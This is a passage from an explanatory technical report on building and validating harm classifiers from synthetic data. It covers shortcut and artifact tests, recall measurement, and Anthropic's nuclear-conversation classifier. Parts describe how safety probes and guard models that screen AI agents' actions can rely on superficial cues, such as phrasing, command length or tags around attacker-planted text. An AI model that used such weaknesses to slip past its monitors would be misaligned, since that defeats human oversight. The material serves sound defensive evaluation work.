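They attribute the remaining errors to thin coverage, saying that these two groups have the smallest shares of harmful training prompts, at 28.7% and 30.1%. But by their own figures, the share was even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and the false-positive rate there was a third as high. Script can't be the whole explanation either, since Indonesian and Vietnamese use the Latin alphabet. Balancing the number of translated prompts evidently did not make the two classes equivalent in every language, and the reason is still unclear.

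### Datasets in which every class is synthetic

Developers can also generate every class in the same way, so that a classifier can't use an example's origin to predict its label. Any remaining drop in performance on real data must then have another cause, such as unrealistic content.

Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024), in *Synset Signset Germany*, did this for German traffic signs. Their software renders each sign in a 3D scene with varied lighting, shadows, camera angles and blur. A generative model trained on photographs of more than 200 worn signs adds dirt and damage. The full dataset has 500 pictures of each of 211 kinds of sign, and 43 of those kinds also appear in a standard collection of real photographs.

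| Training pictures | Accuracy on held-out pictures from the same source | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Synset Signset Germany (synthetic) | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| CATERED (synthetic) | 86.1% | 76.4% |
| Real photographs | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The network trained on the new synthetic signs lost only 1.2 points when Sielemann and colleagues tested it on real ones. This is one of the best results for synthetic training data, but the network's error rate was still 1.7%, about 17 times the 0.1% of the network trained on real photographs.

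CATERED, an older set of simulated signs, did 22 points worse on real photographs than the synthetic set from Sielemann and colleagues. Within each set, the classes were all generated in the same way, so the difference can't come from a link between origin and label. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that their worn textures are more realistic.

Traffic signs are an unusually favourable subject because regulations fix their shapes and colours, and the researchers could start from a chart of all the official designs. Developers have no such chart for a harm they have never seen.

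Network intrusion is closer to a safety problem. In *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) fitted a generator to real records of normal traffic and attacks, then used it to produce synthetic records of both. They trained a classifier on the synthetic records and tested it on real ones. The table gives the F-score averaged over the two classes.

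| Dataset | Measurements per record | Trained on real records | Trained on synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 78 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 45 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Kitsune | 7 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

On the first dataset, synthetic records worked almost as well as real ones. On the other two, the approach failed. The UNSW-NB15 classifier found only 20% of attacks. The Kitsune classifier found every attack, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 94% of normal traffic.

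Vela and Pellicer think the generator needs enough measurements to capture what distinguishes an attack, and they suggest at least about 30 numeric ones. Three datasets are too few to establish a cut-off, and UNSW-NB15 appears to exceed the suggested minimum. The paper also describes the type of generator inconsistently. In any case, making both classes synthetic did not prevent either failure.

One of their results suggests how a link between origin and label can return. On CICIDS2017, training on a mixture of real and synthetic records gave an F-score of 0.87, worse than either kind alone. They attribute this to class balance, since 78% of the mixture was normal traffic, compared with 60% of the synthetic set. If the synthetic part of the mixture kept its own balance, the real part must have been more than 78% normal, so a record that looked synthetic was more likely to be an attack than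 one that looked real. Mixing did no harm on the other two datasets, so this can't be a general rule, but developers who combine real and synthetic data should keep the same class balance in both parts.

Vela and Pellicer fitted their generator to real attack records. They designed their method for investigators who have real evidence but must not train on it directly. Developers with no real positive examples would have to specify the attacks themselves.

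### When harmful edits leave more than harmless ones

The calculation above assumed that control edits leave the trace as often as harmful edits do. In practice, control edits may be smaller and so may leave it less often. For example, making a harmless scene harmful might require regenerating half the picture, while a control edit might only replace a cup.

In the worked example, at least 64% of all negatives must have the trace to keep the best rule from requiring it. If the developers edited every negative, but so lightly that only 60% of the edits left a trace, the best rule would again require both the trace and the harm cue, and recall on real harms would fall back to about 2%, just as if they had edited too few negatives. Developers can reduce this risk by matching the size, position and number of edits across the classes.

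Some differences between the classes are harder to remove because language models refuse some requests to write or translate harmful text. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful translations in each language. If a developer used a less restricted model for only the harmful examples, the two classes would differ in style.

Quality checks can also treat the classes differently. In most languages, HaloGuard's developers used a second model to reject harmful translations that softened the original request. They did not check the harmless translations this way, because a softened harmless prompt is still harmless. This is reasonable for keeping the labels accurate, but the surviving harmful translations may be more literal than the harmless ones.

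The instructions for the harmless twins could also introduce a difference between the classes. They call for one of nine legitimate purposes, such as history, journalism or law, and name four to six real statutes, cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. If those names often appear in the finished prompts, the classifier could learn to label a request safe because it cites a statute. HaloGuard's developers partly guard against this by also adding educational and research pretexts to harmful prompts.

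### Harms that nobody imagined

Matching controls how the two classes differ, but it can't add forms of the harm that the developers didn't think of. In the worked example, recall reaches 90% only because real harms are assumed to have the harm cue as often as the edited positives. Suppose instead that half of real harms take a form nobody anticipated and have the cue only as often as harmless items do, which is 5% of the time. Even if the developers edited every negative perfectly, recall on real harms would be

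0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5%.

The synthetic test set would still show 90%, because it contains only the forms the developers imagined.

Image detectors already show this limit. Sundara Rajan and colleagues tested theirs on pictures from FLUX, a generator whose autoencoder differs substantially from the one used to make their training data. The version trained with paired batches detected only 25.9% of these pictures, compared with 99.5% of Playground's. Guillaro and colleagues likewise expect B-Free to fail on future generators that work completely differently.

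## Tests that reveal artifacts before deployment

Developers who try to treat both classes alike can still make mistakes, as HaloGuard's did when they translated only the harmful prompts. They can check for such mistakes before release without any real positives. The easiest tests need only the dataset, so developers can run them before training the detector. Harder tests need a finished detector, carefully edited examples or people to read the detector's explanations.

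### Weak models trained on irrelevant features

A developer can train a limited model to predict the label from features that should not matter, such as length, file metadata, compression or the text with the harmful part removed. If it succeeds, the full detector could learn the same shortcut.

Language researchers tested the SNLI dataset by training models on only one of the two sentences in each example. SNLI's three labels describe how the sentences relate, so choosing the right label should require reading both. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple word-counting model trained on the second sentences alone still performed well. The crowdworkers who wrote those sentences had habits that hinted at the label, such as adding a purpose ("to help provide for her family") when they wanted a sentence that neither followed from the first nor contradicted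 it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that BERT was 70.1% accurate with only the second sentence and 88.3% accurate with both, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Recent safety datasets have similar problems. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examines TruthfulQA, a set of questions with one true and one false answer each. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) examines collections of safe and unsafe images. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) examine records of AI agents that either did honest work or carried out an attack.

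| Dataset | Features given to the weak model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Negation, hedging and length of the answer | 71.5% |
| LinuxArena (agent records) | Average length of the agent's commands | 91.0% |
| VLGuard (images) | Average colours in a coarse grid | 98.9% |
| MMSafeAware (images) | Average colours in a coarse grid | 100% |

Developers can also train a low-capacity model on the whole input. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, trained a very simple model and a deep network on handwritten digits whose colour revealed the label. On coloured test digits, the simple model scored 97.0% and the deep network 99.9%, but the deep network scored only 38.4% on ordinary digits. When a simple model nearly matches a complex one on a task that ought to be hard, the complex model may also have learned a simple shortcut.

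As with the z-statistic, a high score does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. Ramponi and Tonelli (*Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, 2022) ranked words and word fragments by how strongly they predicted hate speech on four platforms. Two annotators then sorted the top 200 into genuine signs, such as slurs, and misleading ones, such as "people" or the names of minority groups. Their agreement was 0.69 before discussion and 0.83 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so even trained people don't always agree on which features are shortcuts.

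A high score also does not prove that a particular detector uses the feature. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point about language inference. In the LinuxArena data, Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared attacks with honest work of similar command length. An existing monitor still separated them with an AUROC of 89.6%, versus 60.7% for length, so it was not just measuring length.

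A low score can also mislead, because some artifacts appear only when a model receives two parts of the input together. When researchers gave BERT one word from the first SNLI sentence along with the whole second sentence, it solved 15% of the examples it had failed with the second sentence alone. Testing each half of Facade's training pairs separately would also miss the matching usernames. A low score can also occur because the model used for the test is too weak to detect the artifact. Coarse colours gave an AUROC of only about 59% on two other image collections, but classifiers could separate the classes using a larger model's internal representation of the image, without the accompanying request.

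### Shuffled labels and planted shortcuts

A weak model can score above 50% by luck, especially on a small dataset, so the developer needs a way to decide which scores are too high. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a protocol for this. Their model sorts court documents for a legal office and trains mostly on synthetic text. The protocol has three parts:

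1. The developer trains a weak model on surface features, such as metadata, length or the presence of a phrase, and records its score on held-out examples.
2. The developer shuffles the labels at random, repeats the training and scoring many times, and checks that the original score isn't unusually high compared with the shuffled ones.
3. The developer plants a known shortcut in the data and checks that the test detects it.

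If *b* of *B* shuffles score at least as high as the original, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). By convention, a p-value below 0.05 suggests that the score is not due to chance. If the examples come in matched pairs, the developer should swap labels only within each pair, so that the shuffled data keep the pairing.

The third part is necessary because a test on too little data passes almost anything. If each class has *n* examples and a feature has no relation to the label, its AUROC varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about

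√((2*n* + 1)/(12*n*²)).

With 100 examples per class, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is 4.1 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a real shortcut with an AUROC of 55%. With 4,000 per class, the standard error is 0.65 points, and even a trivial difference between the classes can cause the data to fail the test. Developers with a lot of data therefore also need to set a limit on the difference they will accept.

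Antunes and colleagues allow for features that legitimately predict a label. For example, a document that doesn't name the office's institution as a party to the case can reasonably be labeled as not concerning the office. The protocol permits the feature to predict that label only. Among documents that share the feature, it must be possible to tell the labels apart from the text, but not from metadata alone. Developers of a hate speech detector could treat slurs the same way. The protocol removes only shortcuts that someone thought to check for, and Antunes and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot certify that synthetic data are realistic.

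*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) describes a similar test on an image benchmark that its researchers had corrected. They predicted that a model using seven file properties, such as width and file size, would have an AUROC between 40% and 60% and a p-value of at least 0.05. On 88 sets of contrasting items, the AUROC was 59.7%, just inside the range, but the p-value from 1,000 rounds of label swaps was 0.043. Because they had fixed both conditions beforehand, they reported that a weak signal remained. Otherwise, they could easily have cited only the AUROC and called the data clean.

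They also warn that their way of selecting items partly forced the file-property model to fail on the corrected data. The same caution applies to any dataset that developers clean with the test itself. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), which recommends surface tests as a condition for accepting a dataset, reports that removing the worst question pairs from TruthfulQA lowered the six-feature model's score to 52.8%. That model no longer provides an independent check, so the developer should test the cleaned data with different features.

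### Telling edited data from real data

The surface tests cover only the features that a developer lists. A broader test is to train a classifier to tell synthetic examples from real ones. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) recommends this test for synthetic computer logs, with a target AUROC near 50%.

A high AUROC is easier to interpret next to a reference. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested how far three safety benchmarks differed from their training prompts by training a simple classifier on prompt embeddings to predict which set each prompt came from. The AUROC was between 96.4% and 99.8%. When they ran the same procedure on random halves of the training prompts, it was 50.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the method was not creating the difference.

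Comparing synthetic positives with real negatives would give a high AUROC even if the edits were perfect, because only the positives show the harm. Comparing control edits with unedited examples from the same source isolates the trace left by editing, since both groups are harmless. If the classifier can't separate these two groups, the trace is too faint for it to detect, although a larger network might still find it.

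If it can separate them, the trace exists, but the detector may not rely on it. The trace could be equally common in both training classes, or the detector could have learned the harm itself. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined both separability and reliance in classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the internal activations of Llama 3.1, a language model. Using features extracted from those activations by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them into many separate features, a simple classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. But by the paper's measure, only 9.2% of the safety classifier's weight direction overlapped with the directions that identify the dataset. That is well above the 0.4% expected by chance, so the classifier probably relied on the dataset to some extent, but far less than the 96.6% might suggest.

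### Adding and removing the trace

Developers can test whether a detector relies on a trace by changing only the trace, as Nebioglu and colleagues did with inpainted pictures, and checking whether the score changes. If the detector relies on the trace, adding it to harmless items will cause more false alarms, and removing it from positives will cause more misses.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, tested this method on medical images. People with an enlarged heart often have a pacemaker, so a network can learn to diagnose the condition by finding the device. The researchers built three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positives contained the shortcut. In the 50% set, half of the negatives contained it too, so it was useless for prediction. They trained a network on each set, then used a diffusion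 model, a kind of image generator, to add the shortcut to test images without it and remove it from those with it. The table shows the average size of the resulting change in each network's score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Diagnosis | Shortcut | Trained at 100% | Trained at 75% | Trained at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
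| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The changes grew with the strength of the shortcut in training, as expected if the test works. But the scores also changed by up to 0.12 in networks for which the shortcut was not useful in training. Any edit disturbs an image a little, so a developer without a baseline might wrongly take a change of 0.12 as evidence that the network relied on pacemakers.

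The direction of the change helps separate the two effects. At 100%, removing a pacemaker lowered the score by 0.40 on average and adding one raised it by 0.26. At 50%, both averages were within 0.02 of zero because the rises and falls cancelled. Developers also need to test both removal and addition. In the collapsed-lung network trained at 100%, removing a chest drain lowered the score by only 0.04, but adding one raised it by 0.22.

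The method works only if the editor changes the shortcut and nothing else. Weng and colleagues warn that their generator could also alter signs of the disease, because it was trained on images in which the shortcut and the disease occur together. To reduce this risk, they used only images of diseased patients to train the part that recognises the shortcut, and they confined each edit to a small region.

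*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests from a language model's internal activations. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with the same grammar and length, for example by turning it into a question about making bread. Across three models and two collections of requests, the probes wrongly flagged 64% to 79% of these harmless versions. After GPT-4o paraphrased them, the probes flagged between 0% and 17%. GPT-4o had written both versions, so a general trace of its writing can't explain the difference. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests. Consistent with this, the study also found that classifiers based on simple word counts were over 95% accurate on most of the same data.

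A detector built on a language model may also give different answers to the same input, so developers need to separate the effect of an edit from ordinary variation. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this for guards, models that approve or block an AI agent's actions. In one of their datasets, a tag reading "INFORMATION" surrounds text planted by an attacker. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a guard, blocked safe actions 74 percentage points more often when the tag was present. To test whether the guard was reacting to the tag's wording, they replaced the tag with a longer one that described the text as untrusted. They tested each of 64 actions three times per version, alternating between versions, and added a placebo edit that changed only the spacing.

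The new tag lowered blocking by 8.3 points, and the effect remained after the placebo's effect was subtracted. The guard still blocked every unsafe action, so only false alarms fell. The exact wording therefore explains little of the 74-point difference. The rest may be legitimate, since the tag marks text from an untrusted source. The same edit had no net effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, another model used as a guard, and changed only 3 of 64 decisions made by a third model. Developers therefore have to run the test on the detector they will release, and repeat it after retraining.

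### Attributions and internal features

Interventions require developers to suspect a particular artifact first. When they have no suspect, they may use attribution methods, which score each word or pixel by its contribution to the detector's output. If a date stamp scores higher than anything related to the harm, it is worth investigating.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether these methods find shortcuts by planting some in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, a made-up word determined the label. In harder cases, the label depended on two such words appearing together or in a particular order. Models trained on the altered data were nearly 100% accurate on examples with planted words, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance, so the first group must have relied on the planted words. The researchers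 then measured each method's precision, the share of its top-ranked words that were planted.

One method scores each word by its gradient, which measures how much the output changes with a small change to the word's representation. For BERT, its precision was between 87% and 100% when it used the gradient's length, but between 34% and 46% when it averaged the gradient's components. For an older type of network, using the length was often only about 50% precise. Another method found every single-word shortcut in that older network but only 35% of the planted words in one of the two-word cases. Even small choices about the method can therefore determine whether a developer sees the shortcut.

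Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds of explanation for image classifiers when the user didn't know which artifact had been planted. All three were ineffective, especially for artifacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also suggest that a model relied on an artifact when it didn't. Traces of editing in synthetic images are often hard to see too, so this is a serious weakness in using these methods to check detectors of rare harms.

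*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable. Using a measure from information theory, it finds that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a model relies on an unknown artifact. The two results are compatible, because an explanation can contain information that a person cannot read from it. For now, a developer who sees nothing suspicious in the attributions has little evidence that the classifier is free of artifacts.

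Looking at internal features has a similar problem, because the developer must decide what counts as a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Lie* took the 50 features with the most weight in its prompt classifier and measured how much of each feature's importance remained when a dataset was left out of training. With a cut-off of one half, 28% of the features counted as shortcuts, but other reasonable cut-offs gave anything from 14% to 56%. The percentage therefore means little, though a feature that fails this check is still a good candidate for an intervention.

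### A test plan for a text classifier

A hypothetical company wants to detect workplace messages in which an employee offers to sell confidential documents, but it has no real examples. To create the two training classes, a language model edits 4,000 harmless messages into such offers and makes 4,000 control edits, which turn other messages into different harmless ones. The company keeps 2,000 unedited messages and some edited examples of both kinds for testing. The developers write down their thresholds before training the detector.

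| Test | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | AUROC of a weak model using length, punctuation and number of sentences | At most 55% |
| Planted shortcut | Copies of the data, out of 20, in which the weak model exceeds 55% | At least 19 |
| Reference for origin | AUROC between random halves of the unedited messages | 47% to 53% |
| Balance of the trace | AUROC between edited positives and control edits, using a classifier trained to tell control edits from unedited messages | 45% to 55% |
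| Trace added | Rise in the false-positive rate when the language model rephrases unedited messages | At most 1 point |
| Trace removed | Fall in recall when staff rewrite edited positives by hand | At most 5 points |
| Attribution check | Share of planted words that the method ranks first | At least 90% |

If a yes-or-no feature appears in a share *a* of positives and *b* of negatives, its AUROC is ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, so the 55% limit allows a feature to be up to 10 percentage points more common in one class than in the other. The developers plant a shortcut by adding a harmless phrase to 15% of the positives, which should give an AUROC of 57.5%. With 4,000 examples per class, chance alone would rarely bring that below 55%.

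Suppose the weak model scores 63% because the edited offers are longer than the control edits. The developers ask for shorter offers and generate both classes again, and the weak model then scores 52%. That is slightly more than chance would explain with this much data, but it is within the limit.

The origin classifier then separates control edits from unedited messages with an AUROC of 94%, so the language model leaves a strong trace. The same classifier scores only 51% at separating edited positives from control edits, so the trace seems to be about equally common in both classes, and the 94% result is not a failure. But nearly every training example has the trace and real offers written by employees probably won't, so the removal test is the most important one in this plan.

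For that test, staff rewrite 400 held-out positives in their own words, and a second person checks that each is still an offer to sell documents. If a share *l* of the messages lose their flag and a share *g* gain one, recall falls by *l* − *g*, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √((*l* + *g* − (*l* − *g*)²)/*n*).

Suppose 20 messages lose their flag and 12 gain one. Recall falls by 2 points, give or take 2.8, so the true fall is probably no more than 4.8 points and the detector passes. With only 100 messages and the same proportions, the fall could be as large as 7.5 points, and the detector would fail because the sample is too small. The developers apply the same rule to the trace they add. Of the 2,000 unedited messages, 14 gain a flag after rephrasing and 6 lose one. That is a rise of 0.4 points that could be as large as 0.8, so the detector passes this test too.

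The developers use the attribution check only to decide whether they may use the attribution method. They train a copy of the detector on data with planted words and see whether the method finds them. If it does, two reviewers read the words it ranks highest for the real detector and list any that have nothing to do with selling documents. The developers then swap each listed word for a neutral one in held-out positive examples and apply the 5-point limit again.

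If the detector misses any threshold, the developers change the data or the training, then repeat the whole plan using newly generated test examples and the same thresholds. Reusing the old examples would let them keep making changes until the detector passed by luck.

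## Measuring a classifier when no real positives are available

A detector can pass every artifact test and still miss most real harms, because its developers may have imagined the wrong ones. They need to measure its recall, but running it on real traffic helps less than one might expect.

### What real traffic can show

Suppose a platform runs a classifier on 10 million items. It flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 50 are harmful, so precision is 5%. The other 950 flags are false alarms, which gives a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%. The platform also learns how many alerts its reviewers will have to handle.

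Recall is 50 divided by the number of harmful items in the traffic, which nobody knows.

| Harmful items in the traffic | Precision | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.0095% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.0095% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.0095% | 5% |

The platform would see the same 1,000 flags and 50 confirmed harms in all three cases.

Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged items narrows the range slowly. If a share *m* of these items is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful items is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *m* of about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, when reviewers find no harmful items in the sample. If they read 30,000 items and find nothing harmful, the limit is 0.01%. Among nearly 10 million unflagged items, the classifier could still have missed up to about 1,000 harmful ones, and its recall could be anywhere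 from 5% to 100%.

To show that recall is at least 50%, the reviewers would have to read about 580,000 unflagged items without finding any harms. This would take nearly 5,000 hours at 30 seconds per item. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every harm they see. If they overlook one in five, the upper limit on missed harms after 30,000 items rises from 1,000 to 1,250.

Reviewing only the highest-scoring unflagged items takes less work, but it can only show that recall is poor. If the classifier caught 50 harms and reviewers find 40 more among these items, the traffic contained at least 90 and recall is at most 56%. If reviewers find none, the classifier may have good recall, or it may rely on an editing trace and give real harms very low scores.

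Another option is to check the classifier against harms that came to light in some other way. If users' complaints lead to 40 confirmed harms and the classifier had flagged 10 of them, its recall on those harms is 25%. Recall across all traffic is probably lower, since people tend to report blatant cases, which are also easier to detect. Some harms produce no complaints at all, because users don't report conversations in which they asked for help with something like a weapon.

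### How rarity affects alerts

False alarms are a serious problem even for a classifier with good recall. Suppose one message in a million is harmful, and the classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On a service with 10 million messages a day, it would find nine harmful messages on average and raise about 10,000 false alarms. People would have to read about 1,100 alerts for each harmful message they found.

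The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0008%, or one false alarm per 120,000 harmless items, for one alert in ten to be genuine. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate this low takes about 370,000 harmless items with no false alarms. A synthetic test set of a few hundred examples is far too small for this, but real traffic easily supplies enough.

A second check on the alerts can reduce the number of false alarms. If it dismisses 99% of them and keeps 95% of the genuine alerts, about one in 13 of the remaining alerts is genuine, but overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5%.

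### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic faced most of these problems in 2025, when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to build a classifier for nuclear conversations. NNSA staff had spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate possible weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.

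To test the classifier, Anthropic started from example prompts supplied by the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 and that the company avoided real conversations to protect users' privacy. The NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

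The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, because the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed made up 3.8% of the whole set. A set of slightly over 300 prompts would then include roughly 220 concerning and 80 benign ones.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 benign prompts, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 4%. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test was too small to support that.

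The sample size matters less for the detection rate, because with about 220 concerning prompts, chance adds an uncertainty of around 3 points either way. The source of the prompts is a larger problem. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used the NNSA's material both to train the classifier and to test it, so the 94.8% measures how well the classifier recognises the kinds of request that the NNSA described. The test would not have included other kinds of request that a real weapons programme might make.

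The NNSA's experts surely guessed those requests better than Anthropic could have alone, and their check on the labels guards against the errors of labelling by origin. But the agency wrote its list at a level of secrecy that let it share the list with a company, so any warning signs too secret to share would be missing from both the training data and the test.

Anthropic next ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that users had started because of events in the Middle East, a type of false alarm Anthropic had not thought to test for. The synthetic prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly benign, but Anthropic found that real conversations often fell somewhere in between. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, could remove these false alarms because it correctly identified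 the conversations as discussion of the news.

There is much less evidence on recall. The classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of Anthropic's testers sent to Claude without knowing that the classifier was running. The testers had not written these prompts to suit the classifier, so this is some evidence that it works on requests from a new source. But Anthropic does not report how many prompts the testers sent or whether the classifier missed any, so recall cannot be calculated.

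Anthropic does not appear to have published a later detection rate for this classifier, or a false-positive rate from real traffic. In a neighbouring field, the company said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Such cases show that its safeguards catch some real misuse, but, like the 50 confirmed harms in the example above, they don't show how much went undetected.

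### Test positives from another source

Developers can make the test harder by using positives from a process or author that did not contribute to the training data. A classifier that has learned one language model's phrasing should do worse on examples written by a different model or by people.

A detector's scores can change a great deal with the source of the test examples. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models play online commenters. Each simulated commenter had a background, interests and a way of being harmful, and replied to a real discussion on Reddit. In one experiment, the commenters followed the four categories of abuse in CADD, an existing dataset. The table shows how four widely used detectors scored on CADD and on the simulated comments.

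| Detector | Accuracy on CADD | Accuracy on simulated comments |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 90.2% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.4% | 37.2% |
| LlamaGuard 1 | 50.3% | 20.8% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 43.8% | 0.8% |

The detectors' average fell from 63% to 31%. They had averaged between 69% and 94% on five collections of hate speech. The researchers also simulated trolling, where the average was 13.5%, compared with 24% and 29% on two existing collections.

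It's unclear which scores are closer to the detectors' recall on real abuse. The detectors may have learned only common forms of abuse, or the simulated comments may be subtler than most real abuse. Five people judged 100 comments from the trolling experiment and classified about 89% correctly on average, so most of the harmful ones were recognisably harmful. However, the simulated writers of the harmless comments had instructions to be helpful, which made the two kinds easier to tell apart.

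The four detectors ranked in the same order on both sets in the table, so a test with a new source may help in choosing between classifiers even when it estimates recall poorly. However, four detectors are too few to rely on this, and the two LlamaGuard models swapped ranks in the trolling experiment.

A large drop in score on examples from a new source is a clear warning that the original score depended on how the developers made the original examples. A small drop is less informative, since two language models may leave similar traces in their text, and two authors working from the same description of a harm may omit the same forms of it. Developers can make shared omissions less likely by giving the new author only a definition of the harm, without the training examples or the instructions that produced them.

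### Rehearsing on a common harm

A developer can also test the whole method on a harm that has plenty of real examples. Suppose the company from the test plan, which wants to detect employees offering to sell documents, has thousands of real scam messages. One team withholds these. Another team works from a written description of scams, edits harmless messages into positives, trains a classifier, chooses a threshold and records the recall on its synthetic test set. The first team then releases the real scams, and the company measures how far recall falls on them.

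The real examples should stay hidden until the end. Otherwise, developers can choose whatever happens to work on them, as with the best steered positives in the study by Deshpande and colleagues.

The rehearsal measures how well the method worked on scams. The loss can be very different for another harm, as it was for hallucination and sycophancy in the steered-text study, so several rehearsals are much better than one. If the target harm were like a random draw from the same group as *k* rehearsed harms, its loss would have a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of being larger than all of theirs. That chance is 20% after four rehearsals and 5% after 19.

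But a rare or secret harm is not a random draw from a group of common ones. Nearly everyone has read scam messages, including the staff who edit the training examples, and language models have trained on many of them. Withholding a dataset doesn't remove this knowledge, so the edits made when rehearsing with scams will probably be more realistic than edits for a harm nobody on the team has seen. The company can limit this advantage by describing scams in no more detail than the target harm, although the language model would still know what scams look like.

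For these reasons, a rehearsal is better for comparing methods than for predicting recall. If control edits raise recall on real examples of four different harms, the company has good reason to use them on a fifth. An average recall of 80% on those four harms would be weaker evidence that recall on the fifth will also be 80%.

### Blind tests by experts

In a blind test, experts imitate the harm while the people running the classifier don't know when or how. The experts can use methods that the developers never thought of, and the developers can't adjust the system to those methods. Anthropic's internal testers provided something close to this by accident, since neither their prompts nor their timing had anything to do with the classifier.

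A blind test can measure recall only if someone records every attempt, including those the classifier misses. If the experts make 29 independent attempts and the classifier catches them all, its recall on such attempts is above 90% at 95% confidence. Twenty-nine prompts from one person are much weaker evidence, because they are likely to share the same style and ideas.

Google kept this kind of record in its test of Facade. But even at the higher estimate, four attackers found out of 15, the sample is so small that recall for attackers of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%.

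The result also applies only to people who behave as the experts do. A nuclear scientist may ask more precise questions than a real offender would, and an employee playing a thief for two weeks has no reason to be as patient as a spy. Experts can be easier or harder to catch than real offenders, so a developer can't treat recall measured on them as a lower limit. Experts also can't act out every offence. They aren't allowed to produce abuse imagery for a test, for example, so the developer has to depend on someone who already holds the real material.

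### Tests by police and other custodians

A police force, hotline or security agency can run the finished classifier on its own files and return only the totals, as in the Brazilian police test and the experiments at the Polish hotline. Of the four substitutes, only this one measures recall on real examples of the harm.

A measured recall also makes the platform's own figures more useful. If police tested the classifier from the first example and measured a recall of 60%, the platform could estimate from its 50 confirmed harms that the traffic contained about 83, of which the classifier missed about 33.

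This works only if the custodian's files resemble what is on the platform. Police mostly hold material that someone has already found. If similar software found much of it, the collection will contain few of the cases that such software tends to miss, and the measured recall will be too high.

Collections can also go out of date. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385% on the year before, which implies only about 13 in 2024. A test set that police assembled from 2024 cases would therefore have contained hardly any AI-generated videos. This can happen even to a collection as large as the UK's police database, which the factsheet says holds millions of files. The custodian has to keep adding recent cases and report recall separately for each type of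 material.

Developers should set the threshold before the test and get the totals only once. If they keep adjusting the classifier and sending it back, they will gradually fit it to the custodian's files, even without seeing them.

A similar arrangement could work for nuclear secrets. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts had been testing since April of that year whether one of Anthropic's models revealed dangerous information, and that the company believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The experts could check for the gap that the shareable list may have left by running the classifier in the same environment on prompts too secret to share and returning only the number it missed. They would still be writing the prompts themselves, so this wouldn't test the classifier on real attempts.

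### What UK law allows
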